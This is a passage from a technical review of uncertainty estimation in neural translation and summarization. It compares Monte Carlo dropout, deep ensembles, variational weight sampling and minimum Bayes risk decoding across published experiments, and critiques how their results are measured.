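The experiments also compared training-domain sentences with 500 Wikipedia sentences chosen to be as unlike the training data as possible. The average plain log-probability hardly changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, so the deterministic network was almost equally confident about both sets. The average D-TP, which uses weight sampling, fell from −0.592 to −0.685. This shift in the average doesn't show how reliably D-TP would flag a single sentence.

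### Later comparisons

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, worked with the same six language pairs. Dropout-averaged probability correlated best with human ratings for five pairs, and plain probability did for English to Chinese. They then added such scores to a supervised quality estimator, a separate network trained on human ratings. Plain probability was as useful to the estimator as the dropout version, with better results for four pairs and worse for two, and most of the differences were small.

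Their study also includes a near equivalent of the missing control for BLEUVar. They produced several texts from one deterministic network by keeping the translator's weights fixed and altering some words of the source sentence, then measured how similar the translations were. This measure never ranked among the four scores that correlated best with human ratings, while the similarity of dropout translations did for Sinhala, Estonian and Chinese. That is some evidence that having many texts isn't enough. But altering the source can change its meaning, in which case the translations should differ, so word sampling would still be a fairer test.

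In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) applied weight sampling to COMET, a network that rates translations, instead of to a translation model. They used Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles to put confidence intervals around COMET's scores. The average scores agreed with human ratings about as well as ordinary COMET's, or better. But the raw variances were unreliable because they depended on the dropout rate, the number of samples and the language pair. They had to be rescaled on held-out data, so weight sampling didn't remove the need for recalibration.

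*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) proposed two uncertainty-based detectors for hallucinations, which are translations partly or wholly unrelated to the source. One uses the deterministic network's average log-probability per token, and the other uses the dissimilarity between its translation and ten dropout translations. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) reports that the simpler score, log-probability, had proved the most informative of the existing detectors. Dropout was still used for repair, to generate alternative translations after the detector had flagged a bad one. The same paper found a better detector for the most severe hallucinations, which measures how much the source sentence contributed to the output. This detector was twice as accurate as log-probability and also needs only one set of weights.

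## Summarization experiments with Monte Carlo dropout

An article has even more acceptable summaries than a sentence has translations, because the writer chooses what to include as well as how to phrase it. Two studies tried Monte Carlo dropout on summarization. One found that it slightly improved quality on every dataset, while the other found that it consistently reduced quality. Both used summarizers from before 2023 that were far smaller than current language models, so the reasons for the disagreement matter more today than the scores.

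### Keeping the consensus summary

In *Should We Trust This Summary?*, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas used BART and PEGASUS, two pretrained transformers that others had already fine-tuned for summarization, and did no further training. They turned on dropout in every transformer block and ran beam search 10 or 20 times per document, sampling a new network each time. They then used consensus selection, measuring similarity with BLEU.

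They tested this on three datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with bullet points that often copy the article's wording. AESLC consists of emails from the company Enron, with the subject line (four words on average) as the summary. The table gives ROUGE-1, the F1 score for single words shared with the human reference, scaled from 0 to 100. The last column shows the relative increase in ROUGE-1 when they dropped the half of the summaries with the highest BLEUVar, computed from 20 samples.

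| Network and dataset | Deterministic | Consensus of 10 | Consensus of 20 | Rise after dropping half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 42.69 | 42.97 | 43.07 | 13.2% |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 44.90 | 44.93 | 45.32 | 15.8% |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 42.32 | 42.65 | 42.76 | 5.3% |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 41.68 | 42.04 | 42.25 | 8.5% |
| PEGASUS, AESLC | 35.97 | 36.36 | 36.41 | 36.0% |

Using 20 samples improved scores on the full test sets by 0.38 to 0.57 points, but required 20 beam searches instead of one. These gains are reported without error bars and came mostly from documents whose summaries varied across the sampled networks. Among the 10% to 20% of documents with the lowest BLEUVar, neither the consensus summary nor the deterministic one was reliably better.

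The last column is more impressive. For PEGASUS on XSum, ROUGE-1 rises by 15.8%, from 45.3 to about 52.5. Disagreement is clearly informative about quality, but Gidiotis and Tsoumakas didn't rank the same summaries by the deterministic network's own log-probability, so we don't know how much of this gain a single run could have provided. They suggest that filtering helps less on CNN/DailyMail because its summaries are more extractive (closer to copying). The very large rise on AESLC also calls for some caution, because BLEU includes four-word sequences, and on subject lines of about four words it comes close to testing whether two texts are identical.

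### Two examples

A high-uncertainty example from XSum is about a businessman named Choe Peng Sum. The ten dropout summaries either omit his name or give it as John, David or Fraser Choe, and one consists of only a closing bracket and a full stop. BLEUVar, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.96. The consensus summary and the deterministic one are both poor, with ROUGE-1 scores of 22.2 and 21.8. The disagreement among the dropout summaries is a useful warning here, because a user who saw only the deterministic summary, which gives the name as "Choe Swee Swee", would have had no reason to doubt it.

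The low-uncertainty example, with a BLEUVar of 0.38, is about a football club signing two players. The consensus summary is "Torquay United have signed defender Myles Anderson and striker Ruairi Keating." The deterministic summary adds "until the end of the season", which is wrong for Anderson, who had signed permanently. ROUGE-1 is 62.5 for the consensus summary and 52.6 for the deterministic one. Both share the same ten words with the 21-word reference, so the difference comes entirely from the six extra words.

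The sampled networks gave Anderson different first names, however. Three of the ten summaries call him Myles, three call him Lewis, and the others that mention him use Liam, Matt and James. Another three call Keating Myles. BLEUVar stays fairly low because the rest of the sentence is nearly fixed. One of the "Lewis" summaries is otherwise identical to the consensus summary. Its ROUGE-1 would be 56.3, still higher than the score of the deterministic summary, which gets both names right.

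Stock phrasing makes the sampled summaries resemble both each other and the reference, whether or not the facts are right, so BLEUVar and ROUGE share a bias. Santilli and colleagues warned about this kind of shared error, and it probably makes the retention results look somewhat better than they are.

### Averaging token probabilities

Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, compared seven methods on a version of the pretrained transformer T5 with 220 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and 42,000 informal stories from the website Reddit. Three of the methods are familiar: a deterministic network, Monte Carlo dropout with ten samples, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The others were:

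- Batch ensemble, which builds five members into the end of one network and shares everything else between them.
- SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that confidence can fall as an input gets further from the training data.
- SNGP combined with dropout, and SNGP combined with a deep ensemble.

When a method provided several networks, Zablotskaia and colleagues averaged the networks' next-token probabilities at every step and ran one beam search on the average. This produces a single summary, so there is nothing to select from.

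In the table, the ECE column shows the average over the three datasets. The AUROC column shows the average over nine comparisons (three datasets, each with three versions of ROUGE).

| Method | ROUGE-1, XSum | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, Reddit | Token-level ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 40.83 | 41.19 | 26.14 | 0.605 | 0.644 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 40.31 | 40.68 | 24.27 | 0.476 | 0.675 |
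| Batch ensemble | 41.21 | 41.22 | 23.36 | 0.633 | 0.656 |
| SNGP | 40.79 | 41.76 | 26.08 | 0.631 | 0.654 |
| SNGP with dropout | 40.90 | 41.49 | 24.60 | 0.489 | 0.672 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.51 | 41.20 | 26.65 | 0.606 | 0.657 |
| SNGP with deep ensemble | 42.14 | 41.99 | 26.57 | 0.605 | 0.655 |

In their abstract, Zablotskaia and colleagues write that probabilistic methods "consistently improve the model's generation and uncertainty quality". For dropout, the claim about generation is wrong. ROUGE-1 fell on all three datasets, by almost two points on Reddit. ROUGE-2 (which counts word pairs) and ROUGE-L fell as well, except for a rise of 0.01 in ROUGE-2 on CNN/DailyMail. Only the two deep ensembles improved ROUGE-1 everywhere, and the plain one did so on CNN/DailyMail by just 0.01. The paper's conclusion is more careful and warns that a method can reduce ECE without improving ROUGE. (The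 published results also contain a slip: the deep ensemble's average ROUGE-2 appears as 19.81, but its three scores average 15.94.)

Dropout lowered summary quality about as much as nucleus sampling did. Zablotskaia and colleagues also generated summaries from the deterministic network with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.5. These summaries averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 35.08, compared with 35.09 for dropout and 36.05 for the deterministic network with beam search.

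### What the calibration figures can bear

Dropout had the lowest token-level ECE of all the methods, 0.476 compared with 0.605 for the deterministic network. Whether this is good depends on what counts as a correct token, and Zablotskaia and colleagues counted a token as correct only if the reference had the same token at the same position.

Suppose the reference is "Torquay United sign striker Ruairi Keating" and the network leaves out "United". Every later word is one place too early, so four of the five words count as wrong. If the network gave each word a probability of 0.9, it would appear overconfident by 0.7, although nothing in its summary is false.

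By this standard every network in the study looks grossly overconfident, and anything that lowers its probabilities will lower its ECE. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE is the average confidence minus the average accuracy. For example, an average confidence of 0.800 and an accuracy of 0.195 give an ECE of 0.605. As long as no bin became underconfident, subtracting 0.129 from every confidence would reduce the ECE to 0.476 without changing the order of any two tokens. Averaging over dropout networks tends to flatten the next-token probabilities, so at least part of the measured improvement probably comes just from lower confidence. The benchmark doesn't include a temperature-scaled deterministic network for comparison.

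The sequence-level version of ECE is even less informative. It counts a summary as correct only if the whole text matches the reference, and it uses the product of the token probabilities as the confidence. If no summary matches exactly, this ECE equals the average probability the network assigns to its summaries. Dropout reduced it from 0.0011 to 0.0004, but a network that assigned every summary a probability of almost zero would score even better.

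Zablotskaia and colleagues suggest that SNGP helps reduce ECE, because the lowest values often belong to combinations that include it. The table gives little support for this at the token level, where SNGP alone raised ECE from 0.605 to 0.631 and adding it to dropout raised ECE from 0.476 to 0.489. At the sequence level, SNGP alone also raised ECE, although both combinations had slightly lower ECE than dropout or the ensemble alone.

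Better alignment between output and reference would not fully solve the problem, because the references are often poor. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, asked three annotators each to rate five summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a five-point scale. The human-written references came last, averaging 3.92 across factuality, informativeness and fluency, while BART's ordinary output averaged 4.56. A network can therefore score worse on ROUGE or ECE because it wrote a better summary than the reference.

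### Whether dropout ranks summaries better

The AUROC results are some evidence that dropout helps identify bad summaries. Zablotskaia and colleagues called a summary good if its ROUGE score passed a threshold (40 for ROUGE-1, 15 for ROUGE-2 and 30 for ROUGE-L), and measured confidence by the average log-probability per token. Dropout raised AUROC in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 on average.

On XSum and CNN/DailyMail the gains were small but consistent, between 0.016 and 0.022. On Reddit they were 0.097 with ROUGE-1, 0.013 with ROUGE-2 and 0.050 with ROUGE-L, so a method's apparent value on the same dataset can vary severalfold with the choice of quality score. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* raises this concern about summarization in general and proposes a benchmark with 31 quality metrics, which may themselves conflict. The Reddit figures may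 also be noisy, because the average ROUGE-1 is only about 25 and a threshold of 40 probably leaves few good summaries. The AUROC values have no error bars.

The deep ensemble produced better summaries than dropout on every dataset but ranked them less well in eight of the nine comparisons. Its ECE was no better than the deterministic network's, although its average AUROC was slightly higher.

These results agree with the translation experiments, where a text's log-probability predicted its quality modestly better when averaged over dropout networks. But Fomicheva and colleagues kept the translation fixed, while in this benchmark each method scored its own summaries. Since dropout made the summaries worse, part of the change in AUROC could come from a different mix of good and bad texts. Using the dropout networks to score the deterministic network's summary would avoid the loss of quality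 and might keep the better ranking, but Zablotskaia and colleagues didn't try it.

They plotted the rank correlation between log-probability and ROUGE, and report that it generally rises with better calibration. Their abstention curves, which are retention curves read from the other end, are less favourable to dropout. Among the methods that need only one trained model, SNGP with dropout generally had the highest ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum and Reddit it led only after more than 60% of the summaries were discarded. For a user who wants to reject the worst tenth, dropout's better ranking doesn't make up for its weaker summaries.

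Zablotskaia and colleagues found that dropout severely degraded summaries on Reddit, where the language is more varied and the single network was already weak, and they caution against using it in such conditions. They also found that deep ensembles brought no benefit on CNN/DailyMail. They attribute this to the task being easier, since a single network is already fairly well calibrated there and an ensemble can become underconfident. Their token-level ECE doesn't fit this explanation. On CNN/DailyMail, the deterministic network's ECE was 0.769, higher than on the other two datasets, and the ensemble's was 0.778. For underconfidence to produce an ECE that large, at least 78% of tokens would have to match the reference position by position, which is implausible with a ROUGE-1 of 41. The explanation may be wrong, but it is more likely that this ECE can't test it.

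The limitations that Zablotskaia and colleagues state concern the methods more than the measures. They made only basic adaptations to techniques designed for classification, and they believe that text generation needs more, because it proceeds token by token and conditions differ between training and testing. In a preprint of the paper, they wrote more bluntly that the effect "wasn't strong enough to change the course of LLM reliability" and that they didn't know whether it would extend to larger models or other tasks. They suspected that the cause was the training objective, which offers only one reference per input and rewards giving it a high probability.

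### Consensus selection without dropout

A plausible explanation for the conflict over quality is that the studies used different methods to produce one summary from several networks. In the Choe example, one sampled network produced only a bracket and a full stop. Consensus selection discards such a text because it resembles none of the others, whereas averaging still gives the faulty network a tenth of the weight at every step.

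Averaging token probabilities isn't always harmful, however, since the deep ensemble also did it and its summaries improved. *CUED at ProbSum 2023* (Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues, 2023) compared token averaging with consensus selection on the same networks. These were nine copies of a medical version of T5, fine-tuned with different random seeds to list a patient's problems from progress notes. On 237 test notes, the average ROUGE-L was 29.84 for a single network, 30.50 with token averaging and 30.72 with consensus selection. For a second set of nine networks, which received more of each note as input, the corresponding scores were 29.44, 30.04 and 30.30. Both methods helped, and the difference between them was small compared with the variation between individual networks.

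The more likely cause is dropout itself. Each sampled network is missing some of its units and may write worse summaries than the full network. Averaging ten such networks apparently doesn't make up for this loss in quality, while choosing the most typical of ten or twenty summaries does. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas could have tested this by reporting the average quality of their individual dropout summaries, but they give only the consensus results. Differences in model size and fine-tuning between the two studies may also matter.

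If so, their gain may have nothing to do with uncertainty about the weights. Testing this requires a control that samples 20 summaries word by word from the deterministic network and keeps the consensus one. Neither dropout study included this control, but Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, using a deterministic BART on CNN/DailyMail. For each article, they sampled 50 texts directly from the network's probabilities and another 50 at a lower temperature. They then chose the text from the second group with the highest average ROUGE-1 similarity to the first. This raised ROUGE-1 from 43.95 with beam search to 47.70.

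This gain of 3.75 points is far larger than the 0.44 that Gidiotis and Tsoumakas got from dropout with BART on the same dataset. Part of it comes from using the same measure to select summaries and to grade them. In a smaller run with 30 texts in each group, Bertsch and colleagues selected with BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words. ROUGE-1 was still 46.04, compared with 43.98 for greedy choice and 43.16 for beam search with five beams. The two studies differ in the number of texts and the similarity measure, so we can't tell from their gains what dropout contributed. But consensus selection over word samples is clearly enough to produce a gain as large as the one Gidiotis and Tsoumakas observed.

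The success of consensus selection depends on the candidates. Bertsch and colleagues point out that Wiher and colleagues had earlier found it worse than beam search with the same network and dataset, probably because they drew their candidates differently. Soetedjo and colleagues scored each of 16 candidates by its factual agreement with 64 further samples, and averaged the results over deterministic BART, PEGASUS and T5. On CNN/DailyMail, with candidates from word sampling, consensus selection raised ROUGE-1 from 39.96 for a single sampled summary to 40.36. On XSum, with candidates from a beam search designed to produce varied texts, it lowered ROUGE-L from 34.64 to 29.67. Choosing from the same candidates by consistency with the article lowered the score nearly as much, so the candidates probably caused the drop.

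The human ratings suggest that small differences in ROUGE may not matter much to readers either. BART's consensus summaries averaged 4.57 on the five-point scale, nearly the same as its ordinary output.

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared one network with several in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, holding the number of text comparisons equal. They fine-tuned adapters for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and applied consensus selection to texts from one deterministic network trained with AdamW, from four draws of an IVON posterior, and from four separately trained networks. When they compared all the texts with each other, ROUGE-1 on XSum was 33.63 for the single network, 33.39 for the IVON draws and 33.37 for the separately trained networks. On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations, the scores were 46.47, 46.40 and 46.71 in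 the same order.

Weight sampling made almost no difference to ROUGE-1 once the deterministic network also had many texts to choose from. The one possible exception was on a measure of factual consistency for XSum. The separately trained networks scored 32.86 when each text's similarity scores were computed network by network, and the deterministic network scored 27.50. When Daheim and colleagues pooled all the texts first, the separately trained networks scored only 27.40.

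## Experiments that give one network the same computing budget as many

The summarization comparison by Daheim and colleagues is one of several experiments, mostly on translation, that come closest to isolating the effect of weight sampling. These experiments generate candidate texts for the same input with either one network or several, then choose the output using the same rule and the same number of comparisons between texts. Daheim and colleagues also test the mean of the IVON posterior as a single network, which separates the effect of variational training from that of weight sampling.

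### Choosing a text by its expected utility

The selection rule is minimum Bayes risk decoding. A utility function $u(y', y)$ scores a candidate text $y'$ on the assumption that $y$ is the right answer, usually by measuring their similarity. The rule picks the candidate with the highest average score, weighting each possible answer by its probability:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(y', y)$$

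Suppose a network gives all its probability to three translations, and the utility is the F1 score for shared words. This score is 0.60 for the first and second translations, 0.55 for the first and third, and 0.91 for the second and third.

| Candidate | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop shuts at six" | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "The shop closes at five" | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| "The shop closes at five o'clock" | 0.25 | 0.79 |

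The second candidate has the highest score, $0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.91 = 0.82$, although the first is the most probable text. The network assigns 60% of its probability to five o'clock but splits it between two wordings.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the user generates $S$ texts and treats each both as a candidate and as a possible right answer. With equal weights, this is the consensus selection used in the earlier experiments. It takes $S^2$ evaluations of the utility function.

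### Averaging over networks as well

Daheim and colleagues replace the probabilities of one network with an average over the posterior. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the average can go in either of two places:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_y \mathbb{E}_q\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]\, u(y', y) = \arg\max_{y'} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid x, w)\, u(y', y)\Big]$$

If a second sampled network assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three translations above, the average probabilities are 0.6, 0.225 and 0.175. The first candidate now has the highest expected utility, at 0.83 compared with 0.74 for the second.

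The two forms are mathematically equal but suggest different computations. Suppose $K$ networks write $S$ texts each:

- The pooled estimator puts all the texts together and compares each with all of them, which takes $(KS)^2$ comparisons.
- The network-by-network estimator scores each text against those from its own network, and adds up the scores if several networks wrote the same text. This takes $KS^2$ comparisons.

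With ten texts from each of four networks, the pooled estimator needs 1,600 comparisons and the network-by-network estimator needs 400. However, long sampled texts rarely repeat word for word, so the network-by-network estimator will mostly pick a text that resembles others from the same network. Texts from different networks then hardly affect each other's scores, which makes this estimator a weaker test of whether agreement between networks is useful.

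Daheim and colleagues also try averaging next-token probabilities. This produces one set of texts and takes only $S^2$ comparisons, but all the networks have to run together at every step.

The budget for most of the fine-tuning tasks is 1,600 comparisons. The single network generates 40 texts, the pooled estimator uses ten from each of four networks, and the network-by-network estimator uses 20 from each. Only the pooled estimator uses the same number of texts as the single network, which matters because generating texts takes most of the time. On a task of describing restaurants from lists of attributes, the mean network took 6,226 seconds, 402 of them for comparisons. The pooled estimator took 5,880 seconds and the network-by-network estimator 6,299, which is surprisingly little for twice as many texts. The budgets are equal for decoding but not for training.

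### Fine-tuned networks

The fine-tuning experiments all use Gemma-2B adapters and word sampling. The table shows results for the pooled estimator. The ensemble consists of the mean networks from four separate IVON runs.

| Task and measure | AdamW | IVON mean | Four IVON draws | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 19.93 | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish–English, BLEU | 14.75 | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
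| Restaurant descriptions, ROUGE-1 | 67.88 | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |
| XSum, ROUGE-1 | 33.63 | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Sentence similarity, error (lower is better) | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.269 |

The draws beat the mean on every task. For English to German, they gain 1.16 BLEU and raise the score from COMET, a network that rates translations, from 76.60 to 77.42. This is good evidence that weight sampling itself helped, because the two columns have the same training, number of texts and number of comparisons. The draws also come close to the ensemble, which took four times as much training.

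The comparison with AdamW is less consistent. On XSum, where AdamW had the highest ROUGE-1, IVON training had apparently made the single network worse, and weight sampling recovered part of the drop. A measure of factual consistency on XSum followed the same pattern, at 27.50 for AdamW, 23.56 for the IVON mean and 26.07 for the draws. On sentence similarity, where the networks output numbers and the rule averages them, the mean network already had most of the improvement over AdamW.

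Daheim and colleagues also sampled weights from a much narrower distribution than the posterior they had learned. They trained with an effective sample size $\lambda$ of $10^7$ but raised it to $10^9$ for decoding because this worked better, which cut the standard deviation of the sampled weights to a tenth of its training value. The gains therefore don't show that the learned amount of uncertainty was right.

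All of these scores are proxies for correctness. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a text shares with a reference, and even COMET only uses a network to estimate how human raters would score a translation. Using a published conversion rather than human raters, Daheim and colleagues estimate a probability above 85% that people would prefer the English–German translations chosen with several networks.

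### Networks trained from scratch

The advantage of the single posterior disappears for translation models trained from scratch. Daheim and colleagues trained a transformer with 261 million parameters on 3.9 million English–German pairs (WMT14), and one with 39 million on 160,000 German–English pairs (IWSLT14). The table gives BLEU with the pooled estimator for texts generated by word sampling and by beam search.

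| Networks and texts | WMT14, sampling | WMT14, beam | IWSLT14, sampling | IWSLT14, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVON mean, 20 texts | 23.37 | 27.56 | 33.69 | 35.90 |
| IVON mean, 40 texts | 24.30 | 27.53 | 34.53 | 36.07 |
| Four IVON draws, 10 texts each | 24.31 | 27.52 | 34.59 | 35.78 |
| Ensemble of four, 10 texts each | 24.70 | 28.99 | 36.03 | 38.30 |

The first two rows show why the budget matters. On WMT14 with word sampling, four draws score 0.94 BLEU higher than a single network that writes 20 texts, but giving the single network 40 texts produces 0.93 of that gain. With beam search, extra texts and draws from one posterior make almost no difference, and on IWSLT14 the draws do slightly worse than the mean.

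Results for translation from English into Bemba and Rundi, two African languages with about 250,000 to 275,000 training pairs each, follow the same pattern. The ensemble scores highest in every case, beating the 40-text baseline by up to 1.6 BLEU, while the draws stay within about 0.3 BLEU of that baseline. So separately trained networks provide a gain that more texts from one network can't, at least when the alternative is an IVON mean. These experiments have no AdamW baseline.

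The paper's hallucination measurements for these translators need a similar correction. They use LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the source and the translation. With word sampling on WMT14, the score rises from 86.97 for the mean network to 87.36 for the pooled draws, and Daheim and colleagues interpret such gains as a reduction in hallucinations. But the mean network had only 20 texts. With beam search, where more texts hardly help, the mean network scores 88.46 and the pooled draws score 88.42.

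Daheim and colleagues suggest that a posterior over adapters is easier to learn than one over all the weights, which could explain why sampling from the posterior helps after fine-tuning but not after training from scratch. They also suggest that fine-tuned ensembles gain less because their members start from the same pretrained model and end up in the same region of weight space.

They also pooled translations from different existing language models without any training. For German to English, BLEU rose from an average of 24.59 for single models to 26.66 with two models and 29.12 with three. These experiments didn't keep the computing budget equal, since each added model brought ten more texts. Models from different companies are also at best a crude substitute for draws from a posterior.

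### Deciding when to abstain

Expected utility can also serve as a confidence score. If the generated texts all resemble each other, even an average candidate has high expected utility. If they scatter, no candidate does. Daheim and colleagues compare two versions of the score:

$$s_{\text{best}} = \max_{y'} \sum_{y} u(y', y), \qquad s_{\text{total}} = \sum_{y'} \sum_{y} u(y', y)$$

The best-text score measures support for the chosen text, and the total measures agreement among all the texts. On IWSLT14, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring translations and checked whether quality rose as they kept fewer. The total worked slightly better, especially with beam search.

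With word sampling, every method ranked the translations well, including the single network, and ensembles did somewhat better. With beam search, the single network failed completely and averaging next-token probabilities was unreliable. The network-by-network estimator worked much better, particularly with separately trained networks.

The likely reason is that beam search keeps close variants of the same translation. Forty candidates that differ only in a comma or a synonym will agree whether or not they are right. If several networks each run their own beam search, the candidates can differ in more important ways, so their agreement is some evidence of whether they are right. Word sampling gives a single network this variety without changing its weights.

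This affects how much we should conclude from studies that compare a beam score with sampled networks, as Xiao and colleagues did. The IWSLT14 results suggest that their deterministic translator might have done much better with word sampling. They don't prove it, because the score that failed on IWSLT14 was agreement among beam-search texts, whereas Xiao and colleagues used the probability of one such text. Daheim and colleagues also tested abstention on only this one translation dataset, whose test sentences are similar to the training data, so word sampling might not do as well on unfamiliar inputs such as the Dutch sentences.

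Beam search can be a good source of candidates. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among texts from a single network on six question-answering datasets, and beam search consistently beat word sampling. For short answers, sampling often returns the same text several times, while beam search returns distinct texts and gives the same score on every run. The paper also proves that beam search has the smaller error if its candidates cover enough of the total probability. Ten candidates may well cover enough when the answer is the name of a city, but they are unlikely to for a long translation.

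### Diversity and the temperature of the posterior

Daheim and colleagues attribute their results to the diversity of the sampled networks. To measure this diversity, they translated the test set with each network using greedy decoding, then subtracted the average BLEU between the networks' outputs from 100. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so all of this diversity comes from the weights. Sets of networks with more diverse outputs had clearly higher BLEU and COMET scores after selection. Networks sampled from the fine-tuned posterior were more diverse than those sampled from the posteriors trained from scratch, which fits the difference in gains.

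They then increased diversity directly by raising the posterior temperature (lowering $\lambda$) at decoding, which requires no retraining. This improved translation quality at some settings. For IWSLT14 with beam search, higher temperatures also made abstention more reliable. A mixture of four checkpoints from one training run was another low-compute source of diversity, and it could also improve on a single posterior.

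The temperature experiment is better evidence than the correlation, because separately trained networks differ from networks drawn from one posterior in more than diversity. But the same researchers had cooled the fine-tuned posterior for decoding because the learned one was too wide, so there seems to be a best temperature, which users must find by tuning. Adding texts also helped more reliably than adding networks. With word sampling and the network-by-network estimator, adding networks from one posterior stopped helping after four, while adding texts kept bringing strong gains.

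Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, give a formula for when diversity helps. Let $\hat{u}$ be the quality that a human would assign to a candidate, $u_j$ its similarity to the $j$-th of $S$ texts, and $\bar{u}$ the average similarity. Then

$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_j (\hat{u} - u_j)^2}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_j (\bar{u} - u_j)^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

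Suppose the human score is 0.8. Similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 average to exactly 0.8, while 0.7 and 0.7 average to 0.7, which is off by 0.1. The individual errors are the same size in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from diversity. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 are even more diverse, but they also average to 0.7, because one of the individual errors is larger. Sampling from a hotter posterior can have the same result if the extra variety comes from worse texts.

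Kamigaito and colleagues tested diversity by varying the weights of the utility function while keeping the generator fixed. They trained eight versions of each similarity measure from different random seeds and averaged their scores. With 64 texts, this raised COMET from 85.9 to 86.1 for English–German translation and BERTScore from 56.1 to 56.2 on XSum. Going from four texts to 64 with a single version raised the XSum score from 54.2 to 56.1, so on that task adding texts helped far more than adding versions of the measure.

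### Later experiments that sample weights

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) repeated the equal-budget design on mathematics and programming. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8k, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Each method produced 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote on the final number, which is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy was 66.87% with AdamW, 68.31% with the IVON mean and 68.69% with eight solutions from each of four IVON draws.

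Again, most of the gain came before any weight sampling. The remaining 0.38 points amount to about five of the 1,319 test problems. On a Python programming benchmark, AdamW scored best on two of four measures, and the sampled weights led on only one, by 0.08 points.

The draws became more useful as the budget grew. Cong and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 3.7% with 512 solutions per problem, generated from 64 draws. This improvement depended on first setting the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance to zero. They suggest that sampling these weights can badly disrupt the model. The result fits poorly with the Bayesian interpretation, because the method worked best without the weights that had the most posterior uncertainty.

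They also varied the posterior temperature on multiple-choice questions in five college subjects, which differ from the science questions used for fine-tuning. Dividing the variance by five raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and left ECE almost unchanged (12.0% and 12.1%). The mean network reached 42.4% accuracy. Colder sampling was slightly more accurate here, but the differences are about as large as the standard errors for single subjects.

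*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies weight sampling to models that can fill in the positions of a text in any order. It fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights and averages the predictions from several weight draws at each step. The entropy of the averaged predictions determines which positions the model fills first, and their confidence determines how many it fills at once. The method uses the draws to write a single text instead of producing several finished texts to compare.

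### Later experiments that sample only words

Much of the recent work on decision-theoretic decoding leaves the generator's weights fixed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 256 translations per sentence from one network and studied the utility function. BLEU and COMET scores can change when the candidate and reference are swapped. Giving the swapped score more weight generally worsened results for BLEU and COMET but improved them for BERTScore, up to moderately high weights. A gain from using several networks under one utility function may therefore not appear under another.

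*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) computes an uncertainty score by combining a text's probability with its dissimilarity to other samples from the same network. With Mistral 7B on French–English translation, multiplying the two parts gave a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.712, while adding them gave 0.239. When per-token probability replaced the probability of the whole text, the ratio was about 0.74 with either method.

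Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, average over possible decisions rather than over network weights. For a mathematics tutor, the decision is which teaching strategy to follow. Their method generates 32 responses with one network and picks the one with the highest expected utility over the strategies. It scored 0.892 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.858 for ordinary sampling. Choosing the response with the best worst-case utility scored 0.809, because the plausible strategies often included vague answers or telling the student the solution. Ordinary sampling doesn't select among 32 responses, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from averaging over strategies and how much from having more candidates.

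In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) turn 20 sampled texts into simpler objects, such as sets of answers, and compute the best object directly. For a question with several right answers, the result includes each answer that appears in at least half of the samples. If three samples each name a different ocean, the result is the empty set, which amounts to abstaining. They use the expected error of the chosen object as the uncertainty score. On four of five kinds of task, this score ranked outputs by quality better than established scores such as semantic entropy.

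Tomov and colleagues also prove that if a question has one right answer, this expected error can't exceed the average distance between the model's responses and that answer. So when the responses disagree strongly, they must be far from the right answer on average. But responses can agree and still be wrong, as sampled networks can when they share an error.

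## Calibration benchmarks for variational training of language models

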